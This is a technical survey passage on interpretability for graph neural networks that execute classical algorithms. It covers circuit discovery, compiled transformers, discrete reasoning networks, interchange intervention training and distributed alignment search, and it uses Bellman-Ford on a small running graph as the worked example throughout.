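*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this by averaging the derivative over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. As the offer from s falls from 5 to 0, it affects the minimum only below 3, which is the last three-fifths of the way. The average derivative is therefore 0.6, and the estimated change is 0.6 × (0 − 5) = −3, which matches the true change. In practice all the inputs move together, so the estimate is rarely exact. He and colleagues use 20 points.

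Even a rough estimate can be useful. On one language-model task, Syed and colleagues found that the simple scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Yet on two of three tasks, the scores recovered the hand-found circuits better than a slower method based on activation patching.

### From scores to a circuit

A graph network applies the same neurons at every node, so each connection gets four scores on the running graph, one per node. He and colleagues average these scores over the nodes, then over a set of graphs, and only then take the absolute value, so scores with opposite signs can cancel. For example, a connection that raises the output at node a and lowers it equally at node b would appear unimportant.

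The circuit is then built from complete paths:

1. Take the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
2. Among all paths from the network's inputs to its outputs that use this connection, find the one with the largest total score.
3. Add the whole path to the circuit.
4. Repeat until K connections have been picked this way.

Choosing connections only by their scores can leave some that lead nowhere. Hanna and colleagues applied plain edge attribution patching to verb agreement in the language model GPT-2 small, selecting 100 connections and then 200. Removing the dead ends left no connections in either case.

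### Ten connections out of 18,240

He et al. first reproduced the two-layer network of Nerem et al., including its L1 penalty. They trained it on graphs with at most six nodes and tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes, including cycles, trees, random graphs and complete graphs.

The method found a circuit of ten connections, the minimum that the theorem predicts. Each layer has three in the message function and two in the update function.

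On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. The weights outside the circuit probably add only noise. Removing the circuit from the network raised the loss to about 21,870.

That last figure is less dramatic than it looks. For each node the loss is |1 − true distance / output|, summed over the nodes within two edges of the source and averaged over graphs. Dividing by the output makes the loss very large when the output is near zero. If the true distance is 7 and the output is 0.001, that node contributes 6,999. One would expect a loss like this if the remaining weights produced outputs near zero, which is unsurprising after a penalty has pushed most of the weights towards zero.

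The test was also easy. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights, with no corrupted inputs, found the same ten. Only one of the four scoring methods missed the minimal circuit. It scores each connection by the derivative of the loss with respect to that connection's weight, and it needed twelve connections. The experiment shows that attribution patching can recover a known circuit, but not that it is necessary.

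Four more training runs from different starting weights gave circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons. An answer key for these networks can therefore specify the circuit's structure, but not which neurons it will use.

### The circuit shrinks after the network generalises

The full network did well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), but the ten connections of the final circuit did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000. He and colleagues therefore searched for circuits at earlier stages of training. They found one with 73 connections at epoch 1,000, with a test loss of 0.0578, and one with 31 connections at epoch 2,000, with a test loss of 0.0565.

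Earlier research had described networks that first form circuits for memorising the training data and later discard them. He and colleagues instead interpret the extra connections at epoch 1,000 as a necessary part of a circuit that already generalised, which the penalty then compressed.

This makes the network harder to use as ground truth. At epoch 1,000 its distances are already accurate, but the penalty term is still falling, so the theorem's guarantee probably does not apply yet. A method that returned 73 connections at that point would be correct, but it would be marked wrong if the expected answer were ten. Networks trained without such a penalty may never reach the compact form.

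### Reachability from a distance

Next, He and colleagues trained a network on Bellman-Ford and BFS together, the combination that had helped Veličković and colleagues in 2019. Each node has a second input, 1 for the source and 0 elsewhere, and a second output, which is positive if the network classifies the node as reached within two steps. The method found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432.

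| | Shortest-path loss | Reachability accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0519 | 100% |
| Circuit alone | 0.0499 | 98.3% |
| Network without the circuit | 58,038 | 82.0% |

The 82.0% in the last row is the score for classifying every node as reached, because 82.0% of test nodes are reached.

Ten connections are already needed for the distances, which leaves one for BFS. It runs to the reachability output from the neuron that holds the shortest-path distance in the second layer. With x for that neuron's value, the output is

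−0.2927x + 2.6463

This is positive when x is below about 9.04. The network classifies a node as reached if its distance is small enough.

The shortcut makes some sense because Bellman-Ford leaves unreached nodes at 1,000, so the distance already shows whether a node is reachable. A cut-off just below 1,000 would be right on every graph whose weights add up to less than the cut-off. But this circuit adds up weights, which BFS ignores, and then applies a threshold.

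Suppose x equals the distance itself. On the running graph, c is at distance 7 after two steps, so the output is about 0.60 and the network correctly classifies c as reached. If the weight of the edge b–c rises from 2 to 6, c is at distance 11 and the output is about −0.57. The network then classifies c as not reached, although BFS still reaches it in two steps.

The value x may be a multiple of the distance, and He and colleagues do not give the factor, so the cut-off could be well above or below a distance of 9.04. It must still be below 1,000, because the network classifies unreached nodes correctly. The largest distance in the training chains that the theorem prescribes is 9, so if x is close to the distance, training may have placed the cut-off just above the distances the network had to handle.

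The 300 test graphs did not expose the shortcut, presumably because their weights kept every two-step distance below the cut-off. More graphs of the same kind would not help, but several other inputs might:

- **Larger weights.** Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the BFS answer unchanged but pushes distances past the cut-off.
- **A smaller placeholder for infinity.** If unreached nodes start below the cut-off, the network should classify them as reached.
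- **Two different sources.** Add a fifth node d to the running graph, attached only to c, and mark s as the source for distances and d as the source for BFS. Two steps of BFS from d reach c and b. The shortcut would instead classify s, a, b and c as reached, because it uses the distances from s.

Interchange interventions are another way to look for it.

The formula describes the circuit exactly but the full network only approximately. The circuit gets 98.3% of nodes right and the full network gets all of them right, so some of the other connections must also affect the network's reachability predictions. The shortcut would have been hard to find without looking inside the network, because a perfect score on graphs more than thirty times larger than the training graphs would normally be strong evidence that the network had learned the task.

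### One processor for seven algorithms

The last experiment has no known answer. He and colleagues trained one network on seven algorithms. Each algorithm has its own encoder and decoder, and all seven share a two-layer processor that pools by maximum. The setup comes from *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023), a version of the CLRS benchmark in which messages travel only along the edges of the input graph. Training used random graphs with 4 to 16 nodes.

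| Algorithm | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Dijkstra | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Minimum spanning tree, Prim | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Articulation points | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Bridges | 78.7% | 88.2% |

The network does not execute most of these algorithms on larger graphs. It may also make BFS errors on many graphs despite its score, since Minder and colleagues found that their own networks made errors on almost every large graph even with near-perfect node accuracy.

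He and colleagues had no known circuit to compare against, so they judged the circuits they found by their effects. They used two scores from *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of graph networks. Positive fidelity is the share of nodes whose prediction changes when the circuit is removed, so a high value means the circuit is necessary. Negative fidelity is the share whose prediction changes when only the circuit is kept, so a low value means it is sufficient.

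The formulas printed in the MINAR paper subtract the share of changed predictions from one, whereas the original formulas from Amara and colleagues subtract the share of unchanged predictions. If removing a circuit changed 90 predictions out of 100, the original formula would give 0.9 and the printed one 0.1. This is probably a misprint, because He and colleagues interpret high and low values as if they had used the original formulas.

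A combined score, the harmonic mean of positive fidelity and one minus negative fidelity, is high only if a circuit is both necessary and sufficient. If the same circuit alone preserved 95 of 100 predictions, it would score about 0.92. *GraphFramEx* applies these measures to parts of the input graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested them on cases where the correct part was known and found problems. In one setting, positive fidelity was highest for explanations that lacked half of the correct edges.

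On most tasks, the three methods that use gradients found better circuits than ranking by weight size. The derivative with respect to the weight often did best, although it was the only method that missed the ten-connection circuit in the network with a known answer. The order of the methods on that network therefore did not carry over to a denser network trained on harder tasks.

He and colleagues then measured the overlap between two tasks' circuits as the total absolute weight of the connections they share, divided by the total for all connections in either circuit. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped considerably, as did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. This fits the textbook algorithms, since the first three use edge weights and the standard methods for finding articulation points and bridges are built on depth-first search.

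Part of the overlap may come from the choice of corrupted inputs. Only Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford have edge weights to corrupt, so connections that carry those weights into the processor can stand out only on these three tasks. That part of the overlap would reflect a shared input, not necessarily a shared procedure. Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford also usually have the same correct answers, and the network's accuracy on them is nearly identical. The network may well use one procedure for both, in which case it would be wrong to say that it runs both algorithms.

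Overlap is also a poor guide to whether one task's circuit would work on another. Hanna and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT-2 small, naming the country of a capital city and naming the category of an object. The circuits had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the network's performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% on categories. The paper by He and colleagues reports overlaps but does not test one task's circuit on another.

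### Reading the weights

Removing a circuit tests whether the network depends on it, and removing everything else tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Neither test identifies the algorithm. If the ten-connection network counted every edge weight double in its second layer, the method could return the same ten connections, and they would still be necessary and sufficient for what that network does. But the network would compute the distances on the running graph as (2, 4, 9) instead of (2, 3, 7).

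The actual network computes accurate distances, which rules this out, and the theorem connects the accurate, sparse solution to Bellman-Ford. Circuit discovery locates the computation, but someone still has to read the weights to find out what the computation is, as He and colleagues did for the reachability output.

They did so again in a variant where nodes do not send messages to themselves. Pooling then returns only the best offer from a neighbour, and the update function has to compare it with the node's own value. The circuit had 17 connections instead of ten. From the weights, He and colleagues worked out that the first layer computes the minimum as

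min(x, y) = x − σ(x − y)

where x is the best offer, y is the node's own value, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. In step 1 on the running graph, a's best offer is 2 and its own value is 1,000, so the result is 2 − 0 = 2. The source has a best offer of 1,002 and its own value of 0, so the result is 1,002 − 1,002 = 0.

The 17-connection circuit is better evidence for the method than the ten-connection one, because the theorem's count of ten doesn't apply to this network and the extra connections turned out to have a clear purpose. That purpose could be found because there were only 17 connections to read. He and colleagues compare circuits of about 500 or more connections across the seven tasks, and do not work out what those circuits compute. Hanna and colleagues also point out that many different circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour equally well. The "depth-first search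 circuit" is therefore one set of connections that matters when the network attempts depth-first search, which it gets right for 36.4% of nodes on the larger graphs.

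## Networks whose algorithm is fixed by design

He and colleagues could not check the circuits they found in their seven-algorithm network, because nobody knows what that network computes. Researchers have avoided this problem by fixing what a network computes before they test any method on it. They do this by writing the weights directly, limiting what the network can remember between steps, or training it on interventions. The resulting ground truth is more reliable than a training label, but the networks are less like those that ordinary training produces.

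### Compiling an algorithm into a graph network

Saldyt and Kambhampati made the exact networks in their attention comparison by neural compilation, which translates a program into weights without training. Each of their "graph programs" consists of a layout that gives each number in a node's hidden vector a meaning and a rule for updating those numbers.

For Bellman-Ford, each node's vector holds four numbers: the node's distance, a flag for whether the search has reached it, its predecessor's id and its own id. Ids are evenly spaced, so nodes s, a, b and c in the running graph can have ids 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

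| Node | Vector after step 1 | Vector after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| a | 2, 1, 0, 0.25 | 2, 1, 0, 0.25 |
| b | 5, 1, 0, 0.5 | 3, 1, 0.25, 0.5 |
| c | unused, 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 7, 1, 0.5, 0.75 |

The flag does the job of infinity. Nodes ignore offers from neighbours that the search has not reached, and a node with no valid offer attends to itself and keeps its state. An update works like this:

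1. The node scores each valid offer by multiplying the total distance (the neighbour's distance plus the edge weight) by a large negative number.
2. The attention mechanism turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and nearly all the weight falls on the smallest total.
3. The node takes that total as its distance, copies the neighbour's id into its predecessor slot and sets its flag to 1.

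The multiplier has to be large in magnitude because attention takes a weighted average. In step 2, node b compares 5 from s, 3 from a and its own 5. With a multiplier of −1, the 3 from a gets 79% of the weight and b's distance is 3.43. With −10, the distance is within a hundred-millionth of 3.

Near-ties are harder. If two offers differ by 0.01, a multiplier of −10 splits the weight almost evenly between them. The distance is still nearly right, but the predecessor slot holds a mixture of two ids. Mixing ids 0 and 0.5 gives about 0.25, which is the id of a third node that may have made neither offer.

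The smallest compiled network has four numbers per node and about 500 parameters. Saldyt and Kambhampati extended the same pattern to 128 numbers per node, the size of the networks they trained. To make compilation easier, they also changed the architecture, adding edge weights to what a node receives and a table of attention biases with one entry for each pair of nodes. The table fixes the graph size, so a compiled network that uses it can't run on larger graphs.

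Training doesn't find these solutions by itself. Across 1,024 random seeds, the best run of the four-number network scored 59.1% on Bellman-Ford, or 88.8% with the architectural changes, even though the modified network can represent the exact solution.

Training also does not reliably preserve a solution that a network already has. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train compiled networks, accuracy fell to an average of 80.8% in one set of runs and 82.0% in the other. Individual runs varied by about 15 points around these averages, depending on the order of the training examples, and accuracy in the best runs was still 97.7% and 100%.

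Compiled weights are mostly zero, while learned weights are usually dense. The loss changes slowly as the weights move away from the learned Bellman-Ford solution, and faster around the compiled one. The loss is extremely flat around the learned BFS solution, although that solution is not faithful to BFS. Methods that estimate a component's importance from small changes could therefore give quite different results on compiled and learned networks, even if the networks gave the same answers. Saldyt and Kambhampati think compilers could produce denser states, but their own does not.

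### Compiled transformers

Compilers for transformers came first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compile programs written in RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do. RASP has operations that act on each position separately, which become feed-forward layers, and operations that select positions and average their values, which become attention heads. The compiler works in six steps:

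1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List every value that each operation can output. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Turn each operation into a feed-forward or attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
5. Reserve separate directions for each variable in the vector that the layers share.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The sorting program uses the shortcut that the insertion-sort baseline could have used: it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, then uses the counts to put the numbers in order. For [30, 10, 20] the counts are 2, 0 and 1. Here the tester knows that the network uses the shortcut.

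The ground truth is very precise. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its compiled transformer has four layers, two of which do nothing, and 14 numbers at each position. Twelve of these numbers encode the input, one marks whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction.

*ALTA* (2024) describes a later compiler whose transformers apply the same weights in every layer, much as an executor reuses its processor. The number of layers can depend on the input. ALTA also includes an interpreter that runs the program symbolically, so a tester can compare the network's states with the interpreter's. The compiler has only limited support for numerical computation, which would make Bellman-Ford harder to compile, and it can produce only a small part of the weight settings that a transformer can have.

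Compiled weights may be too easy to interpret. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled a large set of transformers and trained another network to recover each one's source program from its weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. A method can therefore return a correct program that differs from the original, and a grader has to decide in advance whether to accept it.

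Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the shared vector into fewer dimensions. They trained a single projection matrix by gradient descent and froze everything else. The compressed networks dropped features they did not need and stored less important ones in overlapping directions, as learned networks seem to do. But the layers do not change, so a component that did nothing before compression still does nothing afterwards.

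### Dropping the hidden history

Another option is to train the network but leave it fewer ways to depart from the algorithm. ForgetNet, by Bohde and colleagues, is a mild version of this, since it passes only decoded hints from one step to the next. It relies on the Markov property, which means that an algorithm's next state depends only on its present one. On the running graph, row 3 of Bellman-Ford follows from row 2 and the edge weights, so it doesn't matter that b's distance was once 5.

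The drawback is the harder training already described. The gated version is easier to train because information can also pass through the processor twice without being decoded in between. It averaged 82.89% over the 30 CLRS algorithms, compared with 78.98% for ForgetNet. Without the penalty on the gate, the amount of hidden information passing through it fell during training but did not reach zero.

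Even when only the decoded hints carry over between steps, a tester still does not know how the network uses them within each step.

### Finite states and checkable steps

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, also restrict the step. After each step, their network must assign every node and edge one of a fixed set of states, such as "reached" and "not reached". Each attention head lets a node receive a message from exactly one neighbour, so the attention weights can't spread out as the graph grows.

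Numbers such as distances are kept separate from the states. They affect attention only through a marker on the edge with the best number. The network can change them only by selecting from a few fixed operations: keep a number, add 1 to it, or pass it between a node and an edge.

The shortest-path task in their experiments uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which settles the nearest unsettled node at each step. When it settles node a in the running graph, an executor of this kind could pass a's distance of 2 to the edge a–b, where it is added to the edge's weight of 1 and stored as 3. Because 3 is less than b's current distance of 5 from s, it becomes b's new distance. The network has to learn when to pass numbers along, but the addition is ordinary arithmetic.

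They trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, with hints and teacher forcing, and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. The table compares their network's results at 1,600 nodes with those of a pointer graph network, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Pointer graph network, nodes correct | Pointer graph network, graphs correct | Discrete network, graphs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
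| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 66.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Eccentricity (greatest distance from a node) | – | 83.0% | 100% |

One network trained on all six tasks also scored 100%. Without the discrete states, the same design did no better than the baselines.

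More important for an answer key is that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova can check the learned algorithm directly. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives, and there are finitely many of each. With two node states and one attention head, for example, a node has only four cases. The check has two parts:

1. Run the network on every possible combination of state and message, and compare the result with the algorithm's transition.
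2. Confirm that marking an edge as having the best number always raises its attention weight, whatever the states at its ends.

If both conditions hold and the run starts in the correct state, every later step is also correct, on a graph of any size. The trained networks passed both checks, which were done by hand. Apart from the sparse Bellman-Ford network's, this is the only result so far that certifies the steps of a network after ordinary gradient training, and it covers several algorithms.

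The certificate requires a researcher to know the algorithm's bookkeeping in advance, because the hints define the states. Since the design also fixes how states correspond to variables, an interpretability method has little left to discover in such a network. These networks can't average over neighbours in a single step, which rules out some CLRS transitions, and training is not guaranteed to produce a correct network.

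Without hints the approach failed, even on BFS. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova searched over graph sizes, numbers of states and training schedules, but no network reached a perfect validation score. They found that the best networks used their k node states to label the layers of nodes at distances 1, 2 and so on from the source, up to about k. Most of the correct pointers were in those layers. Beyond them, the networks' updates no longer resembled BFS.

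For such a network, the correct interpretation is "BFS up to depth k". Using fewer states would rule out this solution, because a network with only two node states and two edge states can't count layers. They argue that if a network with so few states scored perfectly on varied enough validation graphs, it would be correct on all graphs. Training on answers alone could then produce a certified network, but it has not yet done so.

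### A discrete insertion sort

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* covers graph problems. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* applies the idea to insertion sort, which the CLRS baseline had failed to follow. Each number is a node in a chain and can exchange messages only with its neighbours and a virtual node connected to the whole chain. Six states mark a node's role, such as the left or right element of the current comparison.

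To insert the 3 in [2, 4, 6, 3, 7], the network should swap it with 6, then with 4, and stop at 2. The input includes a bit for each pair of neighbours that marks which is larger, so the network doesn't compare numbers itself. It learns which swaps and role changes should follow. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, with every role correct at every step.

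This took one more training signal than Mylonas and Spyropoulos had expected. When the 3 reaches its place, the node that holds 7 must become the next one to insert, but it is too far away to directly receive the result of the comparison with 2, which ended the loop. The virtual node can receive that result because it collects messages from the whole chain. Even so, the network sorted 0% of lists, even at the training length, without a separate target for whether the loop continues or stops, and 100% with it.

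The two researchers had already supplied the chain, the roles, the comparison results and targets for every role and number. The ablation suggests that a network may fail to use information it needs to follow the algorithm if the training targets do not directly require it.

### Training on interventions

Hints and discrete states both act on what a network's state contains. Interchange intervention training acts on what the state does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn the interchange test into a loss:

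loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of ℓ( N(b ← s), A(b ← s) )

N(b ← s) and A(b ← s) are the outputs after a swap, as in the definition of IIA, and ℓ is an ordinary training loss, such as cross-entropy. The researchers choose the alignment map before training and train the network to fit it, so they don't have to search for a map afterwards.

Suppose node a has a distance of 1 after step 1 on a source graph. Swapping that value into Bellman-Ford on the running graph gives distances (1, 2, 4) after step 3, and these become the network's targets. A hint would require only that a's correct distance can be decoded from the state.

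A toy network from Geiger and colleagues makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2  
h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2  
output "true" if h1 + h2 > 1

The network gives the correct output for all four inputs. It would also satisfy hints for x1 and x2, because h1 is at least 0.45 when x1 is 1 and at most 0.05 when x1 is 0, and h2 separates the values of x2 just as clearly.

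Swapping h1 from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Over all swaps of the two variables, the network disagrees with the algorithm on 6 of 32, an IIA of 81.25%. A single training update on one swap raised the IIA to 100% and left the ordinary answers correct.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen map. The guarantee covers changes to one variable at a time, with the others computed as usual. For Bellman-Ford, it would cover a change to a's distance or to b's, but not to both at once. In practice, training also uses only a sample of pairs.

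They compared the method with a technique that closely resembles hints and trains a small classifier to predict each variable from the part of the network aligned with it. In the task, each image shows four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer, and the test images contain digits in positions where they never appeared in training.

| Training | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
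|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Answers and predicted variables | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Interchange interventions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange interventions and predicted variables | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Answers, with extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The gap between the second and third rows overstates the benefit of the interventions themselves. The interventions also swapped states between positions in the grid, which exposed the network to digits in positions missing from the training images. Without these swaps, test accuracy fell to 0.1%. Swapping the images instead of the states recovered most of the accuracy without any interventions.

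The paper's experiment on logical relations between sentences separates the two effects better. Extra training examples gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA, while intervention training gave nearly 100% on both. None of the paper's three tasks is a graph algorithm, but the method needs only an algorithm with named variables, which every CLRS trace supplies.

### InterpBench

Intervention training is incomplete because it never intervenes on the parts of the network that the alignment map leaves out. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and one neuron does so while two others add x and −x to the output. The network's answers are correct, and every swap of the first neuron also gives the correct result. But the other two neurons are active, and swapping just one of them would change the answer.

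Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, close this gap with a second loss, which they call strictness:

strictness loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of ℓ( correct answer for b, N(b ← s) )

Here the swap replaces a component that matches nothing in the algorithm, so the answer should not change. Of the 86 small transformers built this way, 85 came from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of a circuit previously found in GPT-2. The 16 networks analysed in detail were trained until both kinds of swap gave the expected output every time on validation data.

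With the original loss alone, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. With the strictness loss, Gupta and colleagues found that replacing these components' activity with its average or with values from other inputs had little effect, but setting it to zero did affect the output. The effect of zeroing may be harmless, because the loss allows an unused component to add a constant, which zeroing removes and the other replacements preserve. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may also mean the intended circuits are not entirely correct.

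### How unlike ordinary networks are they?

The objection that results on built networks don't transfer to trained ones is easiest to make against Tracr's networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in overlapping directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use such networks to tune circuit-finding methods. Lindner and colleagues concede that their networks may not be realistic, but argue that training could in principle produce such weights. The runs from 1,024 seeds suggest that training rarely does so in practice, at least for graph networks.

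The objection applies less to intervention-trained networks. Gupta and colleagues plot one example in which their network's weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network and quite unlike those of a Tracr network. They also ran a circuit-finding method on all three kinds of network, removed the parts it left out of the circuit and measured the remaining accuracy. Across 11 tasks, the results for their networks tracked those for ordinary networks more closely than the results for Tracr networks did.

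Networks with similar weights and similar responses to one method can still differ in ways that matter. When Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding methods, plain edge attribution patching did poorly, while the slower method of removing connections one by one did well. Syed and colleagues had found the opposite on two of three language-model tasks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right output. Plain attribution patching multiplies by a gradient, so the way the networks were built may have put it at a disadvantage. Averaging the gradient over several points, as Hanna and colleagues propose, did about as well as the slower method.

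Gupta and colleagues present their benchmark as a minimum test, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task will not be faithful in a large language model. The small gradients weaken that argument, because a method could fail on these networks for a reason that doesn't apply to larger ones.

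## Testing for a known algorithm with interchange interventions

The swaps used in intervention training can also test a trained network without changing its weights. The score is hard to interpret, because a flexible test can pass a network that does not run the algorithm and a rigid test can fail one that does.

### One swap on the running graph

The base is the running graph. The source graph has the same edges, but s–b weighs 1 instead of 5 and b–c weighs 10 instead of 2. The tester runs both graphs for one step, replaces b's value in the base run (5) with its value in the source run (1), and lets the base run continue. Bellman-Ford gives these distances for a, b and c:

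| Run | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 5, ∞) | (2, 3, 7) | (2, 3, 5) |
| Source | (2, 1, ∞) | (2, 1, 11) | (2, 1, 11) |
| Base with b's value from the source | (2, 1, ∞) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |

Node b keeps the 1 because no route in the base graph is shorter, and c gets 1 + 2 = 3 through the base graph's own edge. The result, (2, 1, 3), differs from both unaltered runs. To produce it, a network has to combine b's distance from the source run with the weight of b–c from the base graph. Other results would point to other procedures:

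- **(2, 3, 5):** The swap had no effect. The network may work out b's distance again from the graph, or store it somewhere else.
- **(2, 1, 11):** The swapped state carried more than a distance, such as the source graph's weight for b–c.
- **(2, 1, 5):** Node b took the new value but c did not follow, as might happen in a network that had worked out c's answer early, like the insertion-sort network.

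A source with s–b at 4 would be much less useful, because b would drop to 3 in step 2 anyway.

CLRS scores predecessor pointers, but these cannot distinguish (2, 1, 3) from (2, 1, 11). After the swap, a and b point to s, and c points to b, exactly as in the source run. The tester therefore has to decode the distance hints. These are real numbers that a trained network rarely matches exactly, so IIA needs a tolerance. Accepting anything within 0.5 of the prediction would keep 3, 5 and 11 apart.

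### Where to make the swap

The alignment map in this example pairs one variable, b's distance after step 1, with one place in the network, b's vector after one round of message passing. This is a natural choice because each node has its own vector. Step 1 is also convenient because, if messages travel only along edges, no other node can have received b's new distance yet. After step 2, the vectors of a and c may contain information about it.

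Replacing the whole vector swaps everything that b stores, not only its distance. This doesn't affect the comparison with Bellman-Ford for this pair of graphs, because after step 1, b is reached and has s as its predecessor in both runs, so distance is the only one of b's variables that differs. If b were reached in only one of the graphs, the swap would also change its mask and pointer, and the prediction would have to include them.

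Most executors pass both decoded hints and hidden vectors to the next step. If a tester swaps only the hidden vector, the decoded distance of 5 still re-enters through the encoder, and the network receives two conflicting values for b. Swapping both avoids the conflict, and swapping them separately would show which one the network uses. For the networks of Bohde and colleagues that pass on only hints, swapping the hint is enough.

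The tester does not need to know what scale the network uses, because an interchange intervention copies a value the network produced itself. In the sparse shortest-path network with μ₁ = 3, the first layer stores three times the distance, so b has 15 in the base run and 3 in the source run. After the swap, the second layer computes (3 + 3·2) / 3 = 3 for c and min(3, 9) / 3 = 1 for b. The output is (2, 1, 3), as predicted. Writing the unscaled distance 1 into b's state by hand would have made b's output 1/3.

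This works only if both runs use the same scale. A network might divide all distances by the graph's largest weight and multiply by that weight again at the end. The source run would then store b's distance as 1/10, which stands for 0.5 in the base run, where the largest weight is 5. The output would be (1.5, 0.5, 2.5), and the network would fail the test even though it runs Bellman-Ford correctly on every graph, in units scaled to that graph.

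### How distributed alignment search learns a map

Replacing b's whole vector does not show which part of it holds the distance, and no single neuron may hold it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this problem. They illustrate it with a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

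h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2  
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2  
output "true" if h1 + h2 > 1.8

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input's value gives the algorithm two 1s, so the output should be "true". But swapping h1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". The network does contain the algorithm's variables, but each is spread across both neurons, because the neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates equal to x1 and x2, and swapping the first of those gives the right answer.

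DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. For b's distance it would work like this:

1. Choose a place in the network, here b's vector after step 1, and a number k of coordinates to swap.
2. Draw many pairs of graphs and run Bellman-Ford with the swap to get the target for each pair.
3. Run the network on both graphs, rotate b's two vectors, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and finish the base run.
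4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, to bring the output closer to the target.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

If k is 1, the whole procedure amounts to searching for one direction v of length 1. With h_b and h_s for the base and source vectors, the swapped vector is

h' = h_b + ( (h_s − h_b) · v ) v

Only the component along v changes. For larger k, the tester learns k such directions, all orthogonal to each other. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) save computation in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by learning only these k directions instead of the complete rotation. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), training also determines how many directions to swap, which previously required a manual search.

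Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with an IIA of 100% in their network for comparing two pairs of objects. They also reached 100% on a language task with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But in the language task, the swapped part contained the identities of the two words, which the network had not yet reduced to a single relation. An executor could pass the test in the same way. After step 2, b's vector might contain both offers, 5 and 3, and the network might take the minimum only when a later step needs it. Swapping the whole vector would give the right result either way, so the tester would also have to try swapping smaller parts.

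Because an executor reuses its processor, a rotation learned for node b after step 1 should also work for node a after step 4 on a larger graph. If it doesn't, the rotation has probably learned something specific to its training pairs.

### The nearest experiments

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an interchange or DAS test of an executor trained on CLRS traces. The closest work on such a network is the attribution patching by He and colleagues, which scores connections but does not swap a variable of the algorithm.

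*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) limits the information available to transformers that solve graph problems, instead of swapping values inside them. The frozen network processes a graph one block at a time, where a block is a part that stays connected if any single node is removed. For shortest paths, only the network's own predicted distance at the shared node passes between blocks. On the running graph, b joins the triangle s–a–b to the edge b–c, so only b's predicted distance would pass to the second block. This forces later computation to rely on the distance, whereas a swap would test whether the network relies on it when it also has access to everything else.

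*Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) uses interchange interventions on a graph network as a training signal. The network learns expert rules for classifying graphs and does not execute an algorithm.

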